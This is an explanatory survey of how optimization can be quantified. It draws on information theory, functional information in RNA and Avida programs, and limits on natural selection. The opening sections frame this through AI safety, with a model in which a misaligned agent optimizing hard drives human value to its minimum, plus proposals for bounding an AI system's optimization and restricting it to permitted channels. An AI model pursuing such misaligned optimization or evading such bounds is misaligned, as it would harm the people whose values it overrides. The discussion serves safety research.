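# Quantitative measures of optimization from biology and information theory

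## What a measure of optimization needs

In AI safety theory, optimization means any process that makes the outcomes favored by some ordering or goal more likely than they would otherwise have been. Examples include a program searching for the minimum of a function, a farmer mending a tractor so that corn will grow, and natural selection, which has no explicit target. Dovetail's *Optimization*, a page by a research group in agent foundations (the mathematical study of agents and goals), describes optimization as something that "steers the future into a smaller region of the state-space", which is the set of all conditions a system could be in.

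Biologists, information theorists and agent-foundations researchers have each tried to quantify optimization. Their proposals include functional information, bits of optimization, empowerment and transfer entropy. All four are measured in bits, where each bit represents a halving of the possibilities or of a probability. The model for these efforts is Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes how Shannon turned "information" from a vague word into a quantity, with one unit for both English text and telescope images. Whether optimization can be quantified in the same way is an open question.

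### Why researchers want a number

*Defining optimization* attributes the danger of powerful AI to its ability to optimize its environment strongly. A system with a bad goal does little harm if it cannot affect the world. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) proved theorems based on this idea in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. In their model, a human value function and an agent's value function, which may differ, each score the states of the world, and a number k represents the agent's optimizing power. At k = 0, the probabilities of the states do not change. As k grows, the expected score on the agent's function never falls, and in the limit probability concentrates on the states where that score is highest. In a finite world where humans regard no state as perfect, a single wrongly scored state can be enough for unlimited optimization to drive human value to its minimum.

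Cross and colleagues give the example of a railway junction with two trains and four possible switch settings. Humans value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the one that makes the trains collide at 0. The agent agrees about the first three but scores the collision at 1. Suppose that all four settings start equally likely, and that the agent follows a rule they give as one instance of an optimizer. The agent multiplies each setting's probability by e raised to k times its score for that setting, then rescales the probabilities. As the strength k increases and the agent's scores stay the same, expected human value falls from 0.5 at k = 0 to about 0.49 at k = 1, about 0.26 at k = 10 and below 0.01 at k = 50.

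Cross and colleagues take their results as a reason to build systems with limited optimization pressure rather than rely on training before deployment. But k itself is not a measurement, because their definition also allows an optimizer that jumps to the best state at any k above zero. So k = 1 can mean slight influence or total control. Setting such a limit requires a quantity that means the same thing for different systems.

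A number is also useful for detecting shifts in power. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, point out that recognising an AI that is amassing power requires some way to measure power. So does noticing that people are losing theirs, which can happen through many small, unremarkable transfers. As Dovetail's *Our research agenda* acknowledges, the current arguments for existential risk from AI are conceptual and do not give very precise guidance.

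### Bottle caps, livers and valleys

No formal definition of an optimizing system is generally accepted. One natural definition is that a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity ends up much higher than it would if the system did not exist or did something random. In *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, Daniel Filan objects with an example credited to Abram Demski. A bottle's lid keeps in water that would otherwise probably spill or evaporate, so by this definition the lid is optimizing for water in the bottle. Yet the lid is just a rigid object that some other optimizer designed for that purpose. Filan also gives the example of a liver. Its owner would earn nothing without it, but it seems wrong to say that the liver is optimizing the owner's bank balance.

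Filan wants a definition based on the algorithm inside a system, so that one could identify an optimizer without running it. In a later review of the post, Filan knew of no such definition.

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as one that moves from a broad set of starting configurations, its basin of attraction, towards a much smaller set of target configurations, and keeps doing so when disturbed. The capped bottle does not meet this definition. Its water starts inside and stays inside, so the target set is no smaller than the basin, and a molecule placed outside has no tendency to return.

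A ball in a valley passes this test, though. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, and does so again if pushed. The bottom is an attractor, a set of states into which a system settles by itself, and many people feel that settling is too trivial to be called optimization. *Defining optimization* counts attractors anyway, and treats agents as the narrower class of interesting optimizers. Flint sees the difference as one of degree. If a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom is added, the combined system can also cope with a barrier across the slope.

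However, Flint's definition doesn't attribute optimization to a particular part of a system, which safety work requires. Flint responds to the liver example by arguing that only the whole system optimizes, and that asking which part does it is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. That may well be right about livers, but a limit on an AI system's optimization has to apply to the AI system specifically.

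### Entropy, mutual information, divergence and capacity

The measures borrow their arithmetic from information theory, where an outcome of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits. Rarer outcomes carry more. Entropy is the average over all outcomes:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

Pinkard and Waller (2022), in *A visual introduction to information theory*, illustrate entropy with marbles drawn from an urn. If four colours are equally likely, each draw carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so the entropy is 2 bits. If the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the colours carry 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, and the entropy is their weighted average, 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1.75 bits. The entropy is lower because draws from the second urn are a little easier to predict.

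Mutual information is the uncertainty about one thing that disappears, on average, when one learns another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here H(Y|X) is the entropy of Y that remains once X is known. Suppose the urn holds objects in four equally likely colours, and seeing an object's shape always rules out two colours and leaves the other two equally likely. Uncertainty about colour then falls from 2 bits to 1, so shape and colour share 1 bit. They share 2 bits if shape settles the colour and none if it leaves all four colours equally likely. I(X;Y) equals I(Y;X), so it cannot by itself show which variable affects the other.

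KL divergence, or relative entropy, compares two distributions over the same outcomes:

D(p||q) = Σ p(x) log₂(p(x)/q(x))

With p as the uneven urn and q as the even one, the terms are 0.5, 0, −0.125 and −0.125, and the divergence is 0.25 bits. Witten (2018), in *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory*, motivates the formula as a measure of evidence against a wrong theory. If someone believes q while the truth is p, the data they see after N draws will have a probability under q that shrinks roughly as 2 to the power −N·D. At a quarter of a bit per draw, this probability halves with every four further draws. The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. An urn with only blue marbles diverges from the even urn by 2 bits, but the even urn's divergence from the all-blue one is infinite, because drawing a single green marble would rule out the all-blue theory.

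Channel capacity starts from a device that turns inputs into outputs, perhaps with noise, and asks for the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the inputs could produce:

C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y)

The standard example is the binary symmetric channel, a wire that carries a 0 or a 1 and flips it with probability p. *An Introductory Review of Information Theory in the Context of Computational Neuroscience* (2011) gives its capacity as 1 − H(p) bits per use, where H(p) is the entropy of a coin with bias p. If the wire flips one symbol in ten, H(0.1) is about 0.47, so the capacity is about 0.53 bits per use. A sender reaches this capacity by using 0 and 1 equally often. The capacity stays the same even if the sender transmits only zeros and so conveys no information.

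### Five choices behind every number

Anyone who uses these formulas to measure optimization has to choose the space of outcomes, the reference distribution, the ordering or goal, the boundary around the optimizer, and whether to count potential or actual influence. Some measures have one of these choices built into their definition or use no goal at all, but using such a measure is also a choice.

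The choice of outcome space can change a measure of optimization. Three coin tosses have eight possible outcomes if we record the full sequence, but only four if we record just the number of heads. Three heads is one outcome in either case, so under a measure that simply counts outcomes, it is twice as rare when we record the full sequence.

Probabilities fix the coin example, because three heads has probability 1/8 however one lists the outcomes. These probabilities come from a reference distribution, or baseline, which describes what would happen if the optimizer were absent or if some stated default took its place. In *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, Alex Altair imagines space probes that land on a foggy planet and all roll towards the same few spots. This surprises observers until they learn that there are craters under the fog. Altair also considers a rocket carrying samples back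 to Earth. One could compare its arrival with a uniform distribution over the region of space containing both planets, with only the outcomes that release the same energy from the fuel, or with only the orbits of that energy that pass through the launch site. The arrival is less surprising when the baseline includes more of these constraints, and Altair concedes that there is not always an objective answer about which baseline to use.

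One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* calls the default distribution basically the entire problem. Getting a taco is easier in Berkeley than in a desert, and a default distribution that correctly reflected this difference would already contain most of the information the measure should provide.

Some measures need the goal only as a ranking of outcomes, while others need a utility function, which also specifies how much better one outcome is than another. In practice, the goal has to be chosen independently of the outcome being measured. If the goal can be defined afterwards as exactly what the system did, even a rock counts as an excellent optimizer, because it achieves the goal of staying where it is. *Defining optimization* does not treat this as a serious threat to the concept, but says a good definition should deal with it.

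The boundary separates the optimizer from the world it acts on. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) borrows Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may belong to the person or to the surroundings depending on the activity. In software, one can likewise draw the boundary around a whole neural network or around its last few layers, and quantities such as the best available policy can change with that choice. The boundary also affects the baseline. In a passage that a commenter quotes under *Optimisation Measures*, Abram Demski considers a visitor whose friend drives them to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor expects to arrive on time whichever way the friend turns, whereas the obvious baseline has the friend turning at random at every junction. To construct that baseline, one must leave out the friend's competence while keeping what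 one knows about the roads, which is possible only after drawing a boundary around the friend.

The last choice is whether to measure what an optimizer could do or what it does. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, state that their measure, a channel capacity, concerns only an agent's potential to change its future. The sender that transmits only zeros has potential influence but no actual influence. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues distinguish both kinds of influence from the attainment of goals, and show that a person can have enormous influence over things irrelevant to their goals. For safety, potential influence suits a worst-case guarantee, since a system may later use abilities it has not yet used, while actual influence better describes what the system has done so far.

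Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of agency, which they define as the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, holds only relative to a frame of such commitments. Their argument is philosophical, without a formal proof. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then be a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. This is a serious problem for someone who wants to know what agency really is. It matters less for a safety limit if the engineer fixes the frame in advance and states it, because others can then check the number. They still cannot compare it with a number from a different frame, and a developer free to pick the frame afterwards could make almost any system look weak.

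### Two safety properties

Bounded optimization is optimization whose strength stays under a stated limit. Showing that a system meets this definition requires a measure, a threshold, and some assurance that the system stays below the threshold in the situations that matter. The limit can apply to training or to the finished agent. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), named for the rule that a proxy tends to fail once somebody optimizes hard for it, argues for limiting training, either by stopping it early or by restricting what the model can represent. Cross and colleagues' parameter k concerns the finished agent's effect on the world. A bound on training is easier to enforce, but it does not establish how strongly the trained system will steer.

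Channel-restricted optimization affects the world only through a permitted channel or causal path. A chess program may win as decisively as it can by choosing legal moves, but not by distracting its opponent or altering the clock. This is workable because, in Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' model, a goal can affect events only through the actions of whoever holds it, so limiting the information that flows from actions to events also limits how much of the goal can show up in those events. But if the list of actions leaves out a side effect that the system can exploit, the restriction covers only part of the system's influence.

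Neither property implies the other. The chess program can be superhuman and stay within its channel, while a weak program that tampers with the clock may satisfy a generous bound on strength but act outside its channel.

### A marble on a ring

A small example makes it possible to compare the measures on equal terms. A ring has 16 slots, numbered 0 to 15. A marble starts in slot X, with all 16 slots equally likely. A controller picks a shift A from 0 to 15, and the marble moves that many slots around the ring, ending at

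Y = X + A mod 16

where "mod 16" means that the count returns to 0 after 15. From slot 11, a shift of 3 takes the marble to slot 14, and a shift of 7 takes it past 15 to slot 2. There is no noise. Slot 0 is the best place to end.

| Controller | How it picks A | Where the marble ends |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | the same shift every time, say 3 | every slot equally likely |
| Random | any of the 16 shifts, equally likely, whatever X is | every slot equally likely |
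| Sighted | sees X and picks A = −X mod 16 | always slot 0 |

The constant and random controllers follow blind policies, whose actions don't depend on the state of the environment. They leave the marble in slot 0 one time in sixteen, as often as if nobody had touched it. The sighted controller shifts the marble by 5 when it starts in slot 11, and by 12 when it starts in slot 4.

The outcomes are the 16 final slots, and the natural baseline is leaving the marble where it started. The boundary runs around the controller, which can observe only X and act only through A. A bound on optimization would cap how reliably a controller may bring the marble to slot 0. A channel restriction would limit it to acting through A, so it could not tilt the ring, influence where the marble starts or repaint the numbers on the slots.

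## Functional information: how rare a working configuration is

Many different molecules can do the same job. An aptamer is a short strand of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, that folds up and binds to a particular target molecule. The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov tied the complexity of a sequence to how concisely one can specify it. As Quanta Magazine's *Why Everything in the Universe Turns More Complex* (2025) recounts, the biologist Jack Szostak objected that this leaves out what the sequence does. In 2003 he proposed measuring the information in an aptamer by how few strands bind to the target at least as well.

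Hazen, Griffin and colleagues (2007), in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity*, a paper that Szostak co-wrote, extended the idea to any system with many possible configurations. One chooses a function and a scale for how well a configuration performs it. If M(E) of the N possible configurations perform at level E or better, they make up a fraction F(E) = M(E)/N of the total, and the functional information is

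I(E) = −log₂ F(E)

At the lowest level of performance, every configuration qualifies, so F = 1 and I = 0 bits. The maximum is log₂ N, reached when a single configuration outperforms all the others. RNA has four kinds of unit, called nucleotides, so there are 4¹⁰⁰ possible strands of 100 nucleotides and the maximum is 200 bits. If no configuration performs the function, F = 0 and functional information is undefined, because zero has no logarithm.

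Hazen and colleagues illustrate the formula with a ten-letter message meant to bring the fire brigade to the corner of Main Street and Maple Street. FIREONMAIN would work, and so would some misspellings. They guess that about 1,000 of the 26¹⁰ possible strings would get a quick response, which is one string in 140 billion, or about 37 bits. (The paper gives 36, but the difference matters little because the 1,000 is a rough guess.) The maximum for ten letters is 47 bits. Longer messages do not necessarily have more functional information. Any string that starts with FIREATMAINSTANDMAPLEST should summon help whatever comes next, so adding letters after those 22 does not make the working strings rarer.

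The marble on the ring has 16 configurations, one for each slot. If the function is to rest in slot 0, one slot qualifies and the functional information is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. If the function is to rest within two slots of slot 0, five slots qualify and the functional information falls to log₂(16/5) ≈ 1.7 bits.

### Random programs and RNA that binds GTP

Hazen and colleagues tried the measure on Avida, an artificial-life platform whose organisms are small computer programs. In a typical experiment, they randomly generated 10⁷ programs of 100 to 500 instructions, drawn from a set of 26, and recorded which logic and arithmetic tasks each one performed. About one program in a thousand could perform any task even once, which corresponds to a functional information of roughly 10 bits. No program of four instructions or fewer could perform any task.

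They then measured performance by how often a 300-instruction program executed the logic operation NAND. Functional information rose smoothly with the number of executions over most of the range, but it jumped between 48 and 49 executions and again between 58 and 59. These jumps recurred whenever they repeated the experiment. For addition, the first large gap came at 19 executions in programs of 100 instructions and at 69 in programs of 500.

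They attribute the steps to separate "islands" of working programs. Each island is a class of programs that solves the task in its own way and has its own maximum level of function. When the required level exceeds that maximum, the whole class drops out and the remaining programs are suddenly much rarer. Counting the 1s in random strings of 100 digits, where no such classes exist, gives a curve without steps. Carnegie Science's *Complexity*, a page on Hazen's research, reports that the researchers also took one highly functional program of 300 instructions and tried all 7,500 ways of changing a single instruction. The great majority of changes made no difference to its function, as expected if neighboring programs on an island work equally well. It remained an open question whether other systems have such steps.

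The curves also cover only the most common kinds of success, because a random sample of ten million is unlikely to include anything much rarer than one in ten million. That rarity corresponds to about 23 bits, whereas the maximum for a program of 300 instructions is about 1,410 bits.

The laboratory evidence comes from RNA. An experimenter starts with as many as 10¹⁶ random strands, exposes them to a target molecule, keeps the strands that stick, copies them with some mutations and repeats the cycle. In 2004 Carothers and colleagues, including Szostak, analysed 11 classes of aptamer that bind GTP, one of the molecules that cells use to build RNA. The classes differed in sequence and folded shape. Hazen and colleagues report that binding ten times as tightly required about 10 more bits, which means that strands that good were about 1,000 times rarer. The relationship between binding strength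 and information may also have had steps, but the data were too few to establish them.

This is the best evidence that functional information tracks something physical, because it measures how much more information each improvement requires. That amount applies to binding GTP, though, and there is no reason to expect the same amount for another molecule or task.

### How common functional RNAs are

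*How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?* (Higgs, 2026) gives a better idea of where useful RNAs fall on this scale by reviewing estimates for several ribozymes, which are RNAs that speed up chemical reactions. Ribozymes such as the hammerhead make up about one in 10¹² or 10¹³ random sequences, which corresponds to 40 to 43 bits of functional information. To get these figures, Higgs and colleagues counted the base pairs that must match and the single bases that must be right, then allowed for the many ways of inserting random bases without spoiling the structure. A typical experiment starts with about 10¹⁵ sequences, so it should contain hundreds of copies of such a ribozyme, which is consistent with experimenters finding them.

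Higgs uses these figures against Meyer, an advocate of intelligent design who argues that functional molecules are too rare to have arisen by chance. Meyer considers a protein of 150 amino acids and starts from an estimate that one such sequence in 10⁷⁴ is functional. He then includes factors for the type of chemical bond and the left- or right-handedness of each unit, which lower the estimate to one in 10¹⁶⁴, or about 545 bits. He allows at most 10¹⁴⁰ attempts in the history of the universe.

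Higgs replies that the first functional molecules were probably RNAs, and much shorter. The recently discovered ribozyme QT45 has only 45 bases and can copy both itself and its complementary strand. Even if no other sequence of that length could do this, its functional information would be 90 bits, and in practice many sequences can perform any given function. Higgs also leaves out the factors for bonds and handedness, assuming that earlier chemistry had already settled both. Those factors account for 90 of Meyer's 164 powers of ten, so more than half of the 545 bits depends on the chosen starting point. Higgs has the stronger case, because researchers have found ribozymes in pools small enough for a laboratory.

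Evolution does not need a random pool, either. Wachowius, Porebski and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of ATP- and GTP-Binding Aptamers from Single RNA Sequences*, put the frequency of distinct binding motifs in random pools below one in 10¹¹, which corresponds to more than 36 bits. They ran five experiments that each began with copies of a single non-functional strand. The strand had 39 nucleotides in the middle, all A or all U, and a fixed end of 15 nucleotides on each side. In each round, they copied the strands with a deliberately error-prone method and kept those that stuck to ATP, another building block of RNA.

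Two of the five experiments produced strong binders. One strand, found after 8 rounds, bound ATP with a dissociation constant of about 7 micromolar. This constant is the concentration at which half the binding sites are full, so a lower value means tighter binding. The other strand, found after 16 rounds, bound GTP with a constant of about 0.5 micromolar. Even after 24 rounds, none of the pools had become as diverse as a random one.

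Both successes started from strands with a run of A. The two experiments that started from U had yielded no strong binder after 24 rounds. Wachowius and colleagues suggest this is because the known ATP-binding motif consists mostly of A and G, so reaching it from U takes more mutations, and less likely ones. Luck also mattered, because the ATP binder needed a G in a particular place, which came from a copying error that duplicated part of one of the fixed ends.

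Five experiments are too few to estimate a success rate, but they do show that a motif's rarity is not the same as the difficulty of evolving it. The ATP-binding motif is equally rare whichever strand evolution starts from, because functional information depends only on the fraction of possible sequences that work. Mutation, however, moves from one sequence to similar ones, so the same target can be close to one starting point and far from another.

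### Estimating rarity from the sequences that work

For most molecules nobody can count how many sequences work. Adami and C G (2021), in *Emergence of functional information from multivariate correlations*, looked for a way to estimate functional information from known working sequences alone. They start from a difference between two entropies:

I = H(all sequences) − H(working sequences)

This difference reduces to the formula above when all sequences are equally likely and all working sequences are equally likely. If some working sequences are more common than others, the second entropy is smaller and the result is larger. The difference can also measure the information a genome holds about its environment.

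The first entropy is easy to calculate. To estimate the second, one adds up the entropy of each position, subtracts the information that pairs of positions share, and then corrects for groups of three or more. These correlations can account for all of the information. For example, if a two-letter RNA works only when its letters pair up, the working sequences are AU, UA, CG and GC. Four of the 16 possible sequences work, so the functional information is 2 bits. Each position contains all four letters equally often among the working sequences, so it seems to carry no information by itself. The 2 bits appear only when the two positions are considered together.

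Adami and C G tested the approach on a case with a known answer. An exhaustive search of all 26⁹ (more than five trillion) Avida programs of nine instructions had found 36,171 that can replicate themselves. That is one in 150 million, or about 27 bits out of a possible 42. The estimates moved closer to this value as Adami and C G included larger groups of positions. They also scored individual programs. A score based on groups of four separated the replicators almost perfectly from programs that were one instruction away from replicating. When the scores were built from only 36 known replicators, however, the simpler ones did better.

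This approach extends the measure to molecules that nobody could sample at random. Researchers know tens of thousands of variants of HIV protease, a 99-amino-acid enzyme that the virus needs. Earlier work that Adami and C G cite found that the enzyme's functional information fell when patients received antiviral drugs, then rose again as resistance emerged. But the sample contains only variants that the virus's evolution has reached. If an unrelated kind of sequence could do the same job, the sample would miss it and the estimate would be too high.

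### The law of increasing functional information

In *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, Wong, Cleland, Hazen and colleagues (2023) proposed a law of nature based on this measure. The law holds that a system's functional information will increase if many different configurations of the system undergo selection for one or more functions. They intend it to cover living things as well as stars, which build heavier elements out of lighter ones, and the Earth's minerals, which now number more than 5,900 known species.

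Such a broad law needs a broad idea of selection, and Wong and colleagues distinguish three kinds. Static persistence favours configurations that resist decay, such as a stable crystal. Dynamic persistence favours processes that keep themselves going, such as a star or a living cell. The third kind favours systems that can keep developing new functions.

They say functional information can rise in two ways, either because the required level of function goes up or because the space of possibilities expands. The effect of raising the level follows almost directly from the definition, since configurations that reach a higher level can never be more common than those that reach a lower one. The claim that selection keeps raising the level in so many different systems does need evidence. Expanding the space can increase functional information without any improvement in function. If someone adds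 16 useless slots to the ring, the functional information of a marble in slot 0 rises from 4 bits to 5, even though the marble hasn't moved.

Wong and colleagues suggest testing the law on Saturn's moon Titan. They speculate that acetylene on its surface might turn into graphene, a form of carbon that can store hydrogen. The stored hydrogen could help replenish the methane on which Titan's organic chemistry depends. NASA's *Dragonfly* mission could look for the graphene. Finding it would support their account of Titan's chemistry but would not provide a value for functional information in bits, which they concede is difficult to calculate for Titan. The Avida experiments do not support the law either, because Hazen and colleagues drew the programs at random and did not select among them, although Quanta Magazine describes the experiments as showing functional information increasing while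 the programs evolved.

Biologists objected to the law. Root-Bernstein (2024), in *Evolution is not driven by and toward increasing information and complexity*, argued that complexity evolves like any other trait, and that Wong and colleagues had ignored how widespread simple organisms are. Wong, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Root-Bernstein*, answered that some systems, such as minerals, may approach a limit, and that bacteria look simple only if one ignores the communities they live in. They also denied that the law requires an agent steering nature towards a goal. They wrote that the functional information of the biosphere "has clearly increased with time", but gave no calculation.

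The evolutionary geneticist Michael Lynch attacked the law more harshly in *Complexity myths and the misappropriation of evolutionary theory* (2025). Lynch attributes the complexity of some lineages to genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies that weakens selection in small populations. Organisms with cell nuclei have more complicated machinery for making proteins than bacteria, yet they are no faster or more accurate at it. Many parasites have evolved simpler genomes. In passages quoted by Why Evolution Is True's *Michael Lynch takes apart two attempts to forge new evolutionary "laws"* (2025), Lynch objects that the law lacks useful definitions of function and information, and has no methods or data to support it.

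The complaint about definitions goes too far, since the formula is exact once someone has chosen a function. The complaint about data is fair. On parasites, Wong and colleagues had already allowed that organisms can lose functions that are not under selection, even while improving at the function that is. The tapeworm, which has lost its digestive system, is therefore not a counterexample to the law. But this allowance also makes the law harder to refute, because whatever an organism loses, one can look for some other function that improved.

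The astrobiologist Sara Walker told Quanta Magazine that there was no objective way to test the law. Hazen concedes that nobody can calculate the functional information of most physical objects, even a single living cell. He compares this to the asteroid belt, which spacecraft cross safely even though its exact motions can't be calculated either. The comparison is not very reassuring, because navigators have numerical approximations that they can check against the asteroids' observed positions, and nobody has a comparable estimate for a cell.

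In *Why Does Life Exist?*, Bennett (2026) proved a version of the law for a simple mathematical model. Each system in the model has commitments that rule out some future outcomes and permit others. A set of outcomes is then drawn at random, and a system survives only if it permits all of them. Suppose a system permits two of three untested outcomes. If every set is equally likely, the system survives four of the eight possible sets, so its chance of survival is one half. Permitting the third outcome would double that chance.

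Bennett uses the chance of survival as the level of function and measures how rare that level is among currently viable systems. On average, the survivors have at least as much functional information as the group had beforehand. The proof assumes that the probability of a set of demands depends only on how many outcomes it contains, so the sets need not all be equally likely. The proof does not involve complexity, so functional information can rise without complexity rising. However, the theorem covers one round of filtering in a fixed population and defines function as the ability to survive that filter. It does not show whether evolution keeps producing better configurations, which is what the biologists were arguing about.

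Medical researchers have taken up the idea of selection for function. *A new perspective on tumor progression* (2024) applies it to the tumour as a whole, which changes through competition among its cells. *The Role of Selection for Function in Aging and Chronic Diseases* (2025) extends it to ageing, but warns that the word "function" may mislead in that setting. *Selection for Function in Complex Distributed Pathological Systems* (Thomas, Dujon and colleagues, 2026) applies it to disease processes spread through the body. The term "functional information" is also becoming looser. *Organizational Principles of Biological Systems* (2026) includes the law in a list of biological principles, but describes functional information as a system's ability to maintain its integrity and execute functions, rather than as a number of bits.

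### Choosing the function, the space and the weights

Wong and colleagues accept that functional information depends on context, but deny that this makes it subjective, because one can specify the function, the level and the relevant facts about the environment objectively. They are right about the calculation, since two laboratories that agree on what counts as binding GTP, and under what conditions, should get the same number.

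Functional information does not determine which function to choose, and as with goals, one has to choose before looking at the result. For example, Wachowius and colleagues were selecting for ATP binding when they found a strand that binds GTP. The strand stuck to their ATP-coated resin, but they could detect no binding to ATP in solution. It counts as a rare molecule if the function is binding GTP, but not if the function is binding dissolved ATP.

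The formula also requires knowing every possible configuration and how well each one performs. Researchers have done this by exhaustive search for programs of nine instructions. Random sampling can replace exhaustive search when success is fairly common, but Wong and colleagues admit the analysis is not currently feasible for most complex evolving systems. Even when researchers know one configuration works, they generally cannot tell how many others would work as well or better.

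Functional information also assumes that every configuration is equally likely. Suppose a stretch of RNA must consist of ten As. If all four nucleotides are equally common, a random stretch qualifies with probability 1/4¹⁰, which is 20 bits. If half of all nucleotides are A, the figure drops to 10 bits. Real chemistry is uneven in this way. Higgs notes that when RNA copies itself without enzymes, C and G join a growing strand substantially faster than A and U. Hazen and colleagues regard unequal probabilities as a straightforward extension. Mathematically they are, because F becomes the total probability of the configurations that qualify, but those probabilities are hard to find. With this change, the formula has the same form as the one for bits of optimization in agent foundations.

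Even with the right probabilities, functional information describes a configuration, not the process that produced it. A marble in slot 0 has 4 bits whether the sighted controller put it there, the random controller put it there by chance, or somebody tilted the ring. This is a serious gap for an engineer who wants to limit how strongly an AI system steers or to confine it to a permitted channel.

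We can narrow the gap by treating the controllers themselves as the configurations. Suppose a controller is a table listing one shift for each of the 16 starting slots. There are 16¹⁶ such tables, and only the sighted controller's table brings the marble to slot 0 from every start, so its functional information is 64 bits. A constant controller succeeds from one start in 16, and about 64% of all tables do at least that well, so it has about 0.6 bits. The measure now clearly separates the two controllers, but it still does not depend on where a controller came from. The sighted controller's table has 64 bits even if somebody wrote it out in a minute from the rule A = −X mod 16.

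## Information gained by natural selection and information used by organisms

A rare molecule has the same functional information whether evolution, a chemist or luck produced it. To measure the effect of selection itself, population geneticists compare a population under selection with the same population under neutral evolution, in which organisms mutate and reproduce but no type has an advantage. The KL divergence between the distributions with and without selection is the information that selection has added.

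The simplest case is a breeder who keeps only the best fraction f of a population. Let q(x) be the share of type x beforehand. The discarded types fall to zero and every remaining share grows by a factor of 1/f, so that the shares still add up to 1. The ratio p(x)/q(x) is therefore 1/f for every surviving type, and the divergence, which averages the logarithm of this ratio, is

D(p||q) = log₂(1/f)

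Keeping half the population moves its distribution by one bit, and keeping a quarter moves it by two. If a population has 16 equally common types, like the slots on the ring, four rounds of keeping the better half leave only the best type, for a total of four bits. A breeder who kept the worst half would also move the distribution by one bit per round, so the formula measures how strongly the breeder selects, regardless of whether the result is good.

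### Speed limits for evolution

J. B. S. Haldane showed that the number of deaths needed for a gene variant to spread through a whole population does not depend on the strength of selection. In 1961, Motoo Kimura equated this number of deaths with the information gained, as *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) recounts. A variant that spreads from one sixteenth of a population to all of it represents log₂ 16 = 4 bits. If half of each generation dies without breeding, the variant's share can at most double each time, so it needs at least four generations. Kimura's argument therefore implies a limit of one bit per generation when half survive.

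This limit assumes a population so large that chance plays no role. In 1995 R. P. Worden derived a similar limit for the genetic information expressed in an organism's traits, and argued that sexual reproduction would not lift it. David MacKay reached the opposite conclusion in his 2003 textbook on information theory. In his model, a genome has G sites, each of which is either right or wrong. Fitness is the number of right sites, and the fitter half of each generation survives. The population gains about one right site per generation without recombination (the mixing of two parents' genes), and can gain on the order of √G with it.

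Recombination lets a population exceed the old limit whether gains are measured by the number of right sites or by divergence. Suppose the genomes in a very large population have 10,000 such sites, half of them right at the start, and mating thoroughly reshuffles them every generation. If the better half of the organisms survives each generation, the average organism has 75% of its sites right after about 66 generations. By then the population diverges from random genomes by nearly 1,900 bits. An asexual population under the same selection would need at least that many generations to diverge as far. Each asexual organism has only one ancestor in each earlier generation, so its ancestry includes only one bit of selection per generation. A sexual organism has two parents, four grandparents and so on, all of which had to survive selection.

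Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit, which also covers populations small enough for luck to matter. They define the cost of selection, C, as the divergence between the parents that selection picks and the parents that chance would pick. For the breeder, this is log₂(1/f). In one generation the information in the population can rise by at most

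k × N × C

where N is the population size and k is 1 for asexual reproduction, or 2 when selection acts on both parents. The factor N appears because the next generation comes from N separate draws, and selection biases each of them.

Populations get close to this limit only under weak selection. Suppose one organism in a population of 100 carries a new variant. Under neutral evolution the variant has a 1% chance of taking over, so making this certain adds log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits of information. If only the carrier can breed, the variant takes over in a single generation, but the cost of selection is also 6.6 bits. Weak selection adds less information in total, but up to 100 bits for each bit of cost. Strong selection is less efficient because much of its cost goes into making the variant spread faster, which doesn't affect where the population ends up.

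Hledík and colleagues calculate that very weak selection could, in principle, specify a tenth of the human genome in about a million generations. They think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and some probably reversed earlier gains.

Selection must also keep correcting new mutations. According to older arguments, this limits a genome to about 1/μ meaningful sites, where μ is the chance of a copying error at each site. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* used this reasoning to conclude that the meaningful part of human DNA must fit into 25 megabytes, or 100 million bases. An addendum reports that a simulation of a sexually reproducing population did not match this result, and that Wei Dai's version of the program suggested a limit proportional to 1/μ².

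The analysis by Hledík and colleagues supports the addendum. Under weak selection with recombination, the information a population can maintain per bit of cost is about N/(μ(1 + 4Nμ)), which approaches 1/(4μ²) in large populations. In their simulation of 40 organisms with 1,000 sites each, selection maintained 88 bits at a cost of 0.0012 bits per generation. Each site held less than a tenth of a bit, so a search for strongly selected sites would have missed nearly all the information. Nobody has yet proved a general limit on maintenance.

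These limits also apply to artificial selection, including genetic algorithms, which breed computer programs. A developer could cap the information gained by restricting the population size, the severity of selection and the number of generations, but this would not cap what the resulting programs can do. If half the programs in the initial population were already powerful, one bit of selection would be enough to remove the rest.

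### What a genome stores about its environment

Adami, Ofria and Collier (2000), in *Evolution of Biological Complexity*, measure the information that a genome has accumulated about its environment. Mutation keeps scrambling the sites that don't matter, while selection removes organisms with errors at the sites that do. Once a population has settled, one can therefore estimate the information from how much each site varies:

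C = ℓ − Σ H(i)

Here ℓ is the number of sites and H(i) is the entropy of site i across the population, scaled so that a random site has an entropy of 1. A random site contributes nothing to C, and a site that is identical in every organism contributes 1. C depends on the environment. *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that causes respiratory disease, has a complexity of nearly a million base pairs in the nasal passages and close to zero almost anywhere else, because it can't survive there.

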